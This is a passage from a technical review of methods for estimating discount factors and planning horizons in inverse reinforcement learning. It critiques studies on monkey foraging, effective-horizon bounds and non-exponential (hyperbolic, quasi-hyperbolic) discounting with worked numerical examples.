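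After wandering once, an agent is one move from the reward. A step-by-step expert then values the reward at 1 and usually takes it. In the whole-route model, the reward still counts as only 0.1, so the agent chooses almost at random. A small γ in this model therefore makes the agent care less about later rewards and also makes its later choices noisier. Zheng combined the whole-route formula with a step-by-step policy that stays the same over time, and acknowledges that this makes the calculated visits to each state approximate.

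Zheng analysed 753 trials with a monkey foraging alone and 126 with two monkeys, one dominant and one subordinate. For the trials with two monkeys, Zheng modelled the rival in three ways. One used the frequencies of its observed moves, and the other two used one or two levels of strategic reasoning, where each monkey assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply. The gradient method gave these estimates:

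| Situation | Estimated discount factor |
|---|---|
| Alone, starting next to the banana | 0.99 |
| Alone, starting further from the banana | 0.98 |
| Alone, starting at the banana | 0.99 |
| Dominant, with a rival | 0.82, 0.86 or 0.99 |
| Subordinate, with a rival | 0.58, 0.58 or 0.65 |

Zheng takes this to mean that monkeys look far ahead when alone, while subordinates focus on what they can get immediately. That seems plausible, since a rival might take any food that a subordinate leaves for later.

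### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Nobody knows the monkeys' true discount factors, so the experiment can't show whether the method recovers them. The layout of the platforms also makes patience hard to separate from how much a monkey likes banana.

A monkey that starts next to the banana and goes round the pentagon reaches the banana on its first move in one direction and on its fourth in the other. The distances are the same and the only difference is when it gets the banana, so the advantage of the first direction is

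0.95 w₁ (1 − γ³)

From a platform further away, the monkey reaches the banana on its second or third move, so the advantage is 0.95 w₁ (γ − γ²). With w₁ = 10.6 and γ = 0.99, about what Zheng estimated, the two advantages are 0.299 and 0.100. With w₁ = 1.16 and γ = 0.9, they are 0.299 and 0.099. A monkey that is much less patient but also much less keen on banana would therefore choose directions almost identically.

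Other routes could distinguish a smaller food weight from a smaller discount factor, but the fitted model assigns them low probability. From a platform next to the banana, it predicts a move to a non-neighbouring platform only about 1 per cent of the time. Every reported run started with a food weight between 10 and 11 and ended with one between 10.1 and 10.8. Zheng held the weights fixed when plotting the likelihood against the discount factor, γ, so the plots wouldn't show whether a smaller food weight fits just as well.

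The plots show that two of the three models for the subordinates have their highest likelihood at γ = 0.01, the lowest value plotted, although gradient ascent had stopped at about 0.58. The third model, which did best on unseen trials, peaks near its estimate of 0.65. These results still suggest that subordinates are less patient than dominant monkeys, but the size of the estimated difference depends heavily on the model of the rival.

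Zheng's models of competition also predict behaviour that the monkeys didn't show. In one situation, the best model for subordinates predicts that the monkey stays where it is 89 per cent of the time, although real subordinates often moved to a neighbouring platform. Waiting is also hard to interpret from the records, because a monkey busy getting the banana out of its container may appear to choose "stay" several times while its rival eats the corn. Zheng calls the competition models prototypes and advises caution.

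The model for monkeys foraging alone leaves out the first choice of platform. Zheng shows that if all the platforms are equally far from where a monkey starts, the model predicts that any monkey with γ below 1 will most likely go to the banana first. Only 15 per cent of the monkeys did, and 61 per cent started on one of the two corn platforms furthest from the banana. Random choice would give 20 and 40 per cent respectively. The direction the monkeys arrived from or the difficulty of opening the container may explain this, but the model includes neither.

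### Giwa and Lee's earlier method

Zheng's method builds on *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, a 2021 workshop paper by Babatunde Giwa and Chi-Guhn Lee, and on Giwa's 2022 doctoral thesis. Their method also learns reward weights and a discount factor together by gradient ascent on the maximum entropy likelihood. Zheng corrected their calculation, which has to track how often the agent visits each state at each time step because γ weights each step differently.

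Giwa also claimed that if rewards are never negative, the likelihood is jointly concave in the weights and γ, which would guarantee that gradient ascent finds the best solution. Zheng couldn't prove the concavity claim. The monkey plots curve upwards for small γ and downwards for large γ, but some of the fitted rewards are negative, so the plots don't test Giwa's claim directly.

Zheng describes the earlier method as learning a single discount factor along with the reward weights, so Yao and colleagues were not the first to learn an unknown discount factor in inverse reinforcement learning. Their narrower claim, to be the first to study several experts who differ only in their planning horizons, is consistent with Zheng's account.

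### What each approach assumes

All these approaches need some information beyond the choices themselves:

| Approach | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value or prior | Some discount factors are more plausible than others | The choices may be unable to correct it |
| Functional form | The reward follows a known formula | A missing feature can look like patience or impatience |
| Exclusion restriction | Something changes the future but not the present reward | Several discount factors may fit |
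| Several experts | The experts share a reward | Whole families of solutions may fit |

If the reward can take any form, the choices fit all discount factors equally well. Any preference among discount factors must then come from the prior, which is the researcher's judgement, before seeing the data, about which discount factors and rewards are plausible.

Functional forms often contain unstated exclusion restrictions. Zheng's formula gives the banana the same value whether a monkey reaches it on the first move or the fourth. If bananas were worth less to a monkey that had already eaten corn, the estimated discount factor would partly measure its appetite. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption, which uses economic theory to restrict only the general shape of the reward.

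Assuming that experts share a reward is similar to imposing an exclusion restriction, but it equates different people's rewards in the same state rather than one person's rewards in different states. Economists' exclusion restrictions don't require people to share a reward, so a researcher can use them to estimate each person's discount factor separately.

This could help with the doctors who wean patients off ventilators. Suppose that some change in a patient's prospects doesn't affect the immediate reward for weaning, and that the researcher knows the reward for one option, such as waiting. If that restriction leaves only one possible discount factor for each doctor, the researcher can also work out each doctor's reward. The researcher could then check whether the doctors share a reward instead of assuming that they do.

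## Few demonstrations and a deliberately shortened horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that using an expert's true discount factor can hurt when demonstrations are scarce. In their experiments, an observer who assumed a shorter horizon than the expert's own learned a policy closer to the expert's. Yao and colleagues, who also include Doshi-Velez, stress the importance of learning the discount factors correctly, which seems to conflict with this claim.

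### Why a shorter horizon might help

Xu and colleagues consider one expert who always takes the best action. The observer knows the transition dynamics and has N observations, each a state and the expert's action there. Many states may be missing from the data. The observer picks a discount factor γ, which may differ from the expert's γ₀, and learns a reward that fits the observations. The observer then uses the same γ to compute the best policy for that reward. The aim is for this policy to do well under the expert's true reward and γ₀.

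γ determines how far the effect of a reward spreads. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value, so a badly placed reward can change decisions throughout the environment. At γ = 0.7 it keeps less than 3 per cent, so the effect stays local. Xu and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because a longer horizon makes more policies possible, and with few observations the observer is more likely to settle on one that fits the data but is wrong elsewhere.

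A shorter horizon also introduces error, because an observer who ignores distant rewards misrepresents an expert who cares about them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best γ balances the two errors and lies below γ₀.

### The error bound

Their main theorem puts a limit on the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss from any starting state is at most

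2r_max/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(nm/δ) / 2N ) + r_max · [ 1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ) ]

Here all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, n is the number of states, and m is the number of candidate policies, meaning those that are optimal at γ for some permitted reward. (The theorem itself has 2δ in place of δ, but its derivation gives δ.)

The first term accounts for errors in the learned reward, and it shrinks with more observations and grows with γ. The second accounts for the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it is zero when γ = γ₀. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the second term is 100 − 10 = 90 times r_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times r_max.

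Even if the bound holds as stated, it is too loose for choosing a horizon. Suppose there are 100 states and 9 actions, m is 9¹⁰⁰ (the number of deterministic policies), and δ is 5 per cent. Choosing by the bound would then give a discount factor as high as 0.9 only after about 180,000 observations, yet 100 observations, one per state, would reveal the expert's entire policy.

### Does a longer horizon admit more policies?

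Xu and colleagues prove that every candidate policy at one discount factor is also a candidate at any larger one. They find one candidate at γ = 0, and construct an environment with at least n(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ candidates as γ approaches 1, where k is the number of actions.

At γ = 0, there is a single candidate policy only if we know in advance which action brings the highest immediate reward in each state. If that action can differ between permitted rewards, every deterministic policy is already a candidate.

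Even with that action fixed, the number of candidates is the same at every γ above zero. Suppose a policy is optimal for a reward r at discount factor g, with value function V. For any other positive γ, add

(g/γ − 1) · V(s)

to the reward of every action in state s. All values are then multiplied by g/γ, and discounting them by γ gives gV, the same as before. The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so the policy is still optimal. The immediate ranking doesn't change either, because every action in a state gets the same addition. Xu and colleagues use this adjustment to go from a smaller discount factor to a larger one, but it works just as well in reverse.

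In the two rooms, suppose that staying always gives a positive reward and switching gives none. At γ = 0, the only optimal policy is to stay in both rooms. At any positive γ, two other policies can also be optimal, which are to move to A and stay there, or to move to B and stay there. If staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, moving to B is optimal at γ = 0.99 when staying in B gives more than 1.01 per step. At γ = 0.01, staying in B has to give more than 100. The same three policies are therefore possible at every positive γ, and the horizon only changes which rewards produce each one. The horizon could limit which policies are possible if the observer also restricted the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features.

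The proof of the bound has further problems:

- One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the first term should be 1/(1 − γ₀), according to an earlier theorem in the paper. With that correction and a fixed m, the bound changes in a straight line with 1/(1 − γ), so it is lowest either at the shortest horizon or at the true one, and never in between.
- The main text divides the reward error by √N, but the appendix multiplies it by √N. The appendix's version is the one that follows from the stated assumptions, and it gives a bound that gets worse with more data.
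- The proof measures error by the wrong actions that the observer attributes to the expert. An expert who never errs never supplies a wrong action, so this error is always zero. The real difficulty is the states that the observer has not seen, and the measure leaves them out.

The split into a reward error and a planning error still holds because it doesn't depend on these steps. But the theorem doesn't establish that an intermediate horizon is best, so the case for shortening the horizon depends on the experiments.

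### Choosing the horizon by cross-validation

Since an observer doesn't know the best γ, Xu and colleagues choose it together with the reward by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from learning:

1. Put 80 per cent of the observations in a training set and the other 20 per cent in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and γ₀.
3. For each one, learn a reward from the training set and work out the best policy for it.
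4. Count the validation states in which this policy's action differs from the expert's, and keep the discount factor with the fewest errors.

This method is simpler than the searches of Yao and colleagues, and it evaluates discount factors by their predictions rather than by the size of a lead or entropy. But it can be coarse. With 50 observations, the validation set has only 10, so many of the 20 candidates are likely to tie. About half the candidates are also below 0.5, and only about two are above 0.9.

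The procedure uses γ₀ as its upper limit, but a real observer wouldn't know γ₀. With this limit, the experiments also can't show whether a horizon longer than the expert's would do better still.

### Four tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the idea in four grid environments, each with nine actions per square and a 10 per cent chance of a random move.

| Task | Size | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 random goals |
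| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near only the second colour, 0 elsewhere |

They measured the amount of data as the number of observations divided by the number of states. This ratio can exceed 100 per cent because the same state can be observed more than once. They averaged the results over ten random environments per task.

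They adapted two algorithms. The first is Ng and Russell's linear programme, without its sparsity penalty and with the added requirement that the expert's action be strictly best. With this one, the expert's true discount factor was 0.99. The second is an early version of maximum entropy IRL, which adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Here the expert's true horizon was 20 steps, and the observer could assume fewer.

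The best horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks, at every amount of data, and with both algorithms. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell and then rose sharply as the horizon grew. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation produced policies with clearly fewer errors than using the true horizon did. These policies were almost as good as those of an "oracle" that learned from all the observations and chose its horizon by checking every state.

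The selected horizon was long with very few observations, dropped sharply as data accumulated, then gradually rose again. The bound, as Xu and colleagues state it, predicts only the rise. Their explanation for the long initial horizons is that a large γ lowers the reward error by carrying information from the few observed states to their neighbours. That is plausible, but in their bound the reward error always grows with γ.

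With plenty of data, the linear programme made few errors even at very small discount factors. It can set each square's reward separately, which lets it compensate for a wrong discount factor. The maximum entropy algorithm did worse at very short horizons, even with plenty of data, because its reward was a weighted sum of features and so was less flexible.

### How far the results go

In the two gridworlds, the true horizon hardly affects what the expert does. A goal d steps away that gives a reward of 1 per step from arrival onward is worth γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the nearest goal is best for every γ, apart from small effects of the random moves and of goals that lie close together. Shortening the horizon does little harm when a patient and an impatient expert would behave alike.

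Objectworld-linear is a harder test. An expert with γ = 0.99 would walk about 109 extra steps to reach a reward of 3 instead of 1, while one with γ = 0.7 would walk only 3. A shorter horizon still performed better there, but the learned reward could adapt to it.

Some of the advantage may come from how the algorithms handled the data. When the linear programme learns a reward, it treats any unobserved state as the end of the process, so nothing after that state counts, but the final policy takes those later steps into account. This mismatch disappears at γ = 0 and grows with γ, which could make long horizons look worse than they are.

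For the maximum entropy algorithm, Xu and colleagues generated new demonstrations for each horizon, keeping the total number of steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives 5 walks from random starting squares, while a horizon of 5 gives 20, so the demonstrations for the shorter horizon showed the expert starting from more places. Generating new demonstrations avoided a bias that comes from cutting long walks into pieces, but an observer with a fixed set of recordings couldn't do the same. For this reason, the results for the linear programme are better evidence.

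Xu and colleagues also count wrong actions instead of measuring lost value, so an action nearly as good as the expert's counts the same as a disastrous one. They don't compare their policies with direct imitation, which predicted people's actions better than any reward-learning method in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

### Predicting behaviour and recovering a reward

The two papers ask different questions, which explains most of the apparent conflict:

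| | Xu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | One | Two or three |
| Data | A sample of states and actions | Complete policies |
| Tested on | The same environment, including unobserved states | 100 environments with new dynamics |
| Discount factor in the test | The one learned with the reward | A new one, drawn at random |
| Measure | Number of states with a wrong action | Share of achievable value lost |

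The results of Xu and colleagues concern prediction from little data in an unchanged environment. In that setting, the reward and the discount factor only have to work as a pair, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the learned reward was close to the true one or whether it would work under new dynamics.

The walker in the lobby shows how a pair of reward and discount factor can explain an observed choice but fail to predict the choice when the environment changes. With γ₀ = 0.9, the walker passes up a reward of 6 in the café for a reward of 10 in the garden, one step later. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 can explain this by giving the garden a reward of 18, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the corridor becomes one step longer, the garden is worth 8.1 to the walker, who still goes there. Under the observer's pair it is worth only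 4.5, so the observer wrongly predicts that the walker will choose the café.

Knowing the discount factor would have reduced the risk. With γ = 0.9, any garden reward above 6.67 explains the original choice, and only those below 7.41 give the wrong prediction for the longer corridor. With γ = 0.5, any reward above 12 explains the choice, and those up to 24 give the wrong prediction.

Yao and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the rewards that fitted two experts generalised badly, which bears on this second aim. But the discount factors don't all have to be correct, because their linear programming algorithm missed several of the true ones and still learned rewards that generalised well. A wrong discount factor does harm only when it distorts the reward in a way that matters in the new environment.

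### Shortening the horizons of several experts

Neither paper tested what happens when an observer shortens the horizon for each of several experts who share a reward. The method of Xu and colleagues would be easy to apply to each expert separately, but the horizons chosen this way might be incompatible.

In the two-room example, halving both experts' discount factors does not make the predictions worse if the reward for being in B doubles. But suppose cross-validation lowers only the patient expert's discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.6, and leaves the other expert's at 0.5. If the reward depends only on the room, the patient expert's choices now require a reward of 1.5 for being in B, while the other expert's choices still require a reward of 1, so no shared reward fits both.

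If the reward may also depend on the action, the observer can match both experts' log-odds of choosing B with a reward of 4 for being there and a penalty of 1.5 for choosing it:

0.6 × 4 − 1.5 = 0.9

0.5 × 4 − 1.5 = 0.5

The fit is perfect, but the penalty doesn't exist. An expert with γ = 0 would choose B half the time, but this reward predicts 18 per cent.

A horizon chosen this way also depends on how much data the observer has. If one doctor has treated 40 ventilated patients and another 400, cross-validation could give them different discount factors even if they plan equally far ahead, and the observer could wrongly conclude that one is more short-sighted than the other.

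It might be safer to multiply all the discount factors by one number, chosen by cross-validation, which would at least preserve the order of the experts. Because the experts share a reward, all their demonstrations help to estimate it, so there may also be less overfitting to prevent. An experiment could compare true, separately reduced and jointly reduced discount factors with different amounts of data. It would have to test each on unobserved states in the original environment and on environments with new dynamics, because the best choice may differ between the two.

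## Experts who do not discount exponentially

Every method so far describes an expert's patience with a single number γ, so each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Research on people and other animals often finds a different pattern, in which the first steps of delay cost a lot and later ones cost little. The best-known formula for this is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward that arrives after t steps a weight of

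d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means less patience.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example with k = 1 and steps of one day. Someone can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so they plan to wait for the larger payment. But when the 30th day comes, they face the original choice and take the $100.

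An exponential expert never changes their mind like this, because the later payment is always worth 1.1γ times the earlier one, however far away both are. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider any discount function d(t) that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, a result they credit to earlier work.

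### Resolute, naive and sophisticated planners

An expert whose preferences will change can deal with this in several ways. Skalse and Abate illustrate them with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. The person can go home for a reward of 0 instead of buying, or after buying but before exercising. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

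Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Three kinds of planner respond differently:

| Planner | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Follows the plan that looks best now, and wrongly expects to stick to it | Buys, then goes home |
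| Sophisticated | Predicts their own later choices and picks the best action given those | Goes home without buying |

With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. Skalse and Abate do not try to settle which planner best describes people.

Applying the softmax to each planner's Q-values gives noisy versions of these planners. Unlike entropy-regularised experts, they get no bonus for randomness and ignore their future noise when they plan. At a temperature of 1, the naive expert buys a membership 73 per cent of the time and the sophisticated expert 27 per cent. Once at the gym, each exercises 27 per cent of the time.

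Suppose an observer watches the naive expert, assumes exponential discounting, and sets the reward for going home to 0. The expert usually goes home from the gym, so under this model the gym adds nothing to the value of a membership. The observer must conclude that buying has an immediate reward of 1, whatever the discount factor, although its true reward is −1. The observer would then predict that the expert usually buys a membership even if the gym is closed.

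Evans and colleagues show a similar mistake with an agent who passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. In three episodes, the agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that assumes preferences do not change infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their own model, which allows for naive and sophisticated hyperbolic planners, gives a probability of only 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This figure depends on the observer's prior probability of very noisy behaviour.

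An agent's route is evidence of what kind of planner it is. A naive agent takes the short way to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer way to avoid it. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such routes, they rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

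### The feasible set for one expert

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a noisy naive or sophisticated expert determines the reward only up to one number per state, as with an exponential expert. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. Skalse and Abate call the change from one such reward to the other naive or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on which Q-values it uses.

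However, there is no simple formula for the new reward. In the gym example, suppose we lower the reward for enjoying the benefits from 30 to 18. Raising the reward for exercising from −16 to −10 keeps the choice at the gym the same, since −10 + 18/2 is still −1. With an exponential expert and γ = 0.5, these two changes would cancel out in every earlier decision too. But for the hyperbolic expert at home, exercising and its benefits are now worth −10/2 + 18/3 = 1 instead of 2.

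The naive expert plans to exercise, so we also have to raise the reward for buying from −1 to 0. The sophisticated expert expects to go home from the gym without exercising, so their reward for buying stays at −1. The correction to an early reward therefore depends on what the expert expects to do later. Skalse and Abate construct the new reward by starting from the last states and working backwards.

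This requires an environment where the process always ends within a fixed number of steps, whatever the expert does, so the expert can never return to a state they have left. Hyperbolic discounting needs some restriction of this kind because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … sum to infinity, which would give a constant positive reward received forever infinite value.

None of the three environments that Yao and colleagues used meets the condition. In the four-state environment, an expert can fail any number of times before leaving the first state, and in the gridworlds an expert can revisit squares.

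Without a fixed limit, even a sophisticated expert's behaviour becomes harder to define. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the expert chooses between a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps and an immediate reward of 1, after which the same choice almost always returns two steps later. Choosing the large reward now is worth 3.3. Taking the small reward now and choosing the large one next time is worth about 4.1, so an expert who expects to choose the large reward next time should take the small one now. But always taking the small reward is worth only 3.0, so an expert who expects to keep doing that should choose the large one now. A sophisticated expert who follows the same rule every time therefore has to randomise.

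### Rewards that one expert cannot tell apart and another can

Theorem 8 of Skalse and Abate shows that an observer who learns a reward from an expert with one discount function can mispredict an agent with another, even if the observer knows the expert's discount function and exact policy. Let |S| be the number of states, not counting the end of the process. If the two discount functions differ anywhere in the first |S| − 1 steps, there is an environment where, for any true reward, another reward gives the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. This holds for all three kinds of planner.

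The proof uses a chain of states. In the first state, the expert can either stop and collect a reward or enter the chain, where every action leads to the next state until the process ends. Suppose the discount functions d₁ and d₂ differ at step t. Add x to the reward for stopping and x/d₁(t) to the reward at step t of the chain. Under d₁, both options gain x, so the expert's choices stay the same. Under d₂, stopping gains x but entering the chain gains x · d₂(t)/d₁(t), which is a different amount.

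For example, compare a hyperbolic expert who has k = 1 with an exponential agent who has γ = 0.5. Both give a reward one step away a weight of 1/2, but at two steps the weights are 1/3 and 1/4. A chain of three states is long enough to separate them:

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping now | 2 | 6 |
| Reward two steps later | 9 | 21 |
| Hyperbolic expert's log-odds of waiting | 3 − 2 = 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
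| Exponential agent's log-odds of waiting | 2.25 − 2 = 0.25 | 5.25 − 6 = −0.75 |

We cannot distinguish the two rewards using data from the hyperbolic expert, however much we collect, but the exponential agent usually waits under the original reward and usually stops under the altered one. Increasing x would make the difference as large as we like.

The published proof divides by d₁(t), so it doesn't work for an expert who ignores everything beyond a certain step. The proof is easy to repair, because when d₁(t) is zero we can change the reward at step t alone without affecting what the expert does.

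Theorem 8 shows only that the problem occurs in at least one environment. Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments with a fixed limit on their length, but requires the discount functions d₁ and d₂ to differ at the first step. The environment must also contain a non-terminal state whose probability of coming next depends on the expert's action. The proof adds x to the reward for entering such a state and subtracts x/d₁(1) from the reward for leaving it one step later. These changes cancel under d₁ but not under d₂.

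This argument works for naive and sophisticated experts because they always discount from the present moment. Skalse and Abate also state the theorem for resolute experts, but it can fail for them. A resolute expert discounts from the start of the process, so the two changes may cancel at one time and not at another.

One of the paper's examples shows this. The expert chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later, and faces this choice either at the start or after two steps. With k = 1 and a temperature of 1, a resolute expert's log-odds of taking the 2 are 2 − 3/2 = 0.5 at the start and 2/3 − 3/4 = −0.08 after two steps. These log-odds give two different equations in the two rewards, so the observer can solve for both and predict behaviour under any other discount function. As with the corridor of two lengths, the second equation comes from observing the same rewards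 at different delays.

### Several experts with the wrong discount curve

Skalse and Abate's theorems do not cover several experts who share a reward. Their chain example suggests that a second expert could help, because the two rewards that an observer cannot distinguish from one expert's behaviour produce different behaviour in the other. But the observer would need to know both discount functions. Yao and colleagues' algorithms search for one exponential discount factor per expert, and they can fail in two ways if the experts do not discount exponentially.

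The first is that the model fits perfectly and the shared reward absorbs the error. Take the decision with the corridor, where experts choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 10 after either one or two steps. Economists often describe people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of bγᵗ, while an immediate reward keeps its full weight. The number b measures present bias, and b = 1 gives exponential discounting. If every expert has b = 0.75, their log-odds of waiting are

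0.75γ · 10 − 2 = 7.5γ − 2 after one step

0.75γ² · 10 − 2 = 7.5γ² − 2 after two steps

These are exactly the log-odds of exponential experts for whom the later reward is 7.5. The observer recovers the correct discount factors and early reward, but underestimates the later reward by a quarter. The observer could not detect this error by adding more delays or more experts with the same present bias. The error would matter only when someone could have the later reward immediately, because the reward would then be worth 10 to them.

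The size of this error depends on the kind of reward. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated an average b of 0.94 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97), after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). A single exponential factor may be a reasonable approximation for choices about money, but a worse one for choices about health or effort. These are averages across studies, and the exponential model would fit less well for experts who differ in their present bias.

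The second possibility is that no exact solution exists. Suppose three experts discount hyperbolically, with k equal to 2, 1 and 0.25, and face the same two versions of the corridor. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can fit any two of them perfectly, but each pair leads to a different reward:

| Experts observed | Early reward | Later reward | Inferred discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
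| k = 2 and k = 1 | 0.51 | 6.68 | 0.28 and 0.52 |
| k = 2 and k = 0.25 | 0.35 | 8.04 | 0.21 and 0.79 |
| k = 1 and k = 0.25 | −0.43 | 7.32 | 0.35 and 0.76 |
| True rewards | 2 | 10 | |

The last pair makes the early reward look like a small penalty. No shared reward fits all three experts exactly, because each pair allows only one reward and the three rewards differ.

The observer could in principle tell from this that something is wrong, but they could easily miss it. A fitted model with an early reward of 0.25, a later reward of 7.75 and discount factors of 0.20, 0.43 and 0.80 predicts every choice probability to within three percentage points. The observer would need roughly a thousand choices from one expert to notice even the largest discrepancy. Yet the model's early reward is far too small. An expert offered the early reward or nothing would take it 88 per cent of the time, but the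 model predicts 56 per cent.

An algorithm that accepts small mismatches, such as Yao and colleagues' maximum entropy method, might return a compromise like this. The observer might then think they had found the experts' discount factors, even though no such factors exist.

### What the theorems cover

These calculations show that both problems can happen with several experts, but not how common or serious they are elsewhere. The theorems in Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper assume that the observer knows the expert's discount function, and the paper leaves the case where the observer assumes the wrong function to future work.

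In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which errors in the model of a single expert's behaviour still let an observer learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For the entropy-regularised model, the only such error is a wrong temperature. Using the wrong exponential discount factor or treating a hyperbolic expert as exponential can therefore lead to a wrong ranking, unless the environment is too simple for the difference to show.

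If the reward can take any form, the exponential model can fit the behavior of any single noisy expert, but it may fail to fit several experts who share a reward. Neither paper has a theorem on how many experts, or how much variety in the environment, it would take to rule the model out.

### Fitting the discount curve as well

An observer could avoid assuming exponential discounting by learning the shape of the discount curve. Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences, the value of k and the kind of planner together, with a prior over each. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a method for estimating the parameters of a general discount function from decisions in continuous time.

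Giving each expert in the corridor their own present bias b, as well as their own γ, makes the reward harder to identify, because the observer can double the later reward and halve every b without changing any choice. Observing the experts in longer corridors doesn't help, because the later reward and b always appear multiplied together. To separate the two, the observer would also need to see the experts choose when that reward is available immediately, since b then has no effect.
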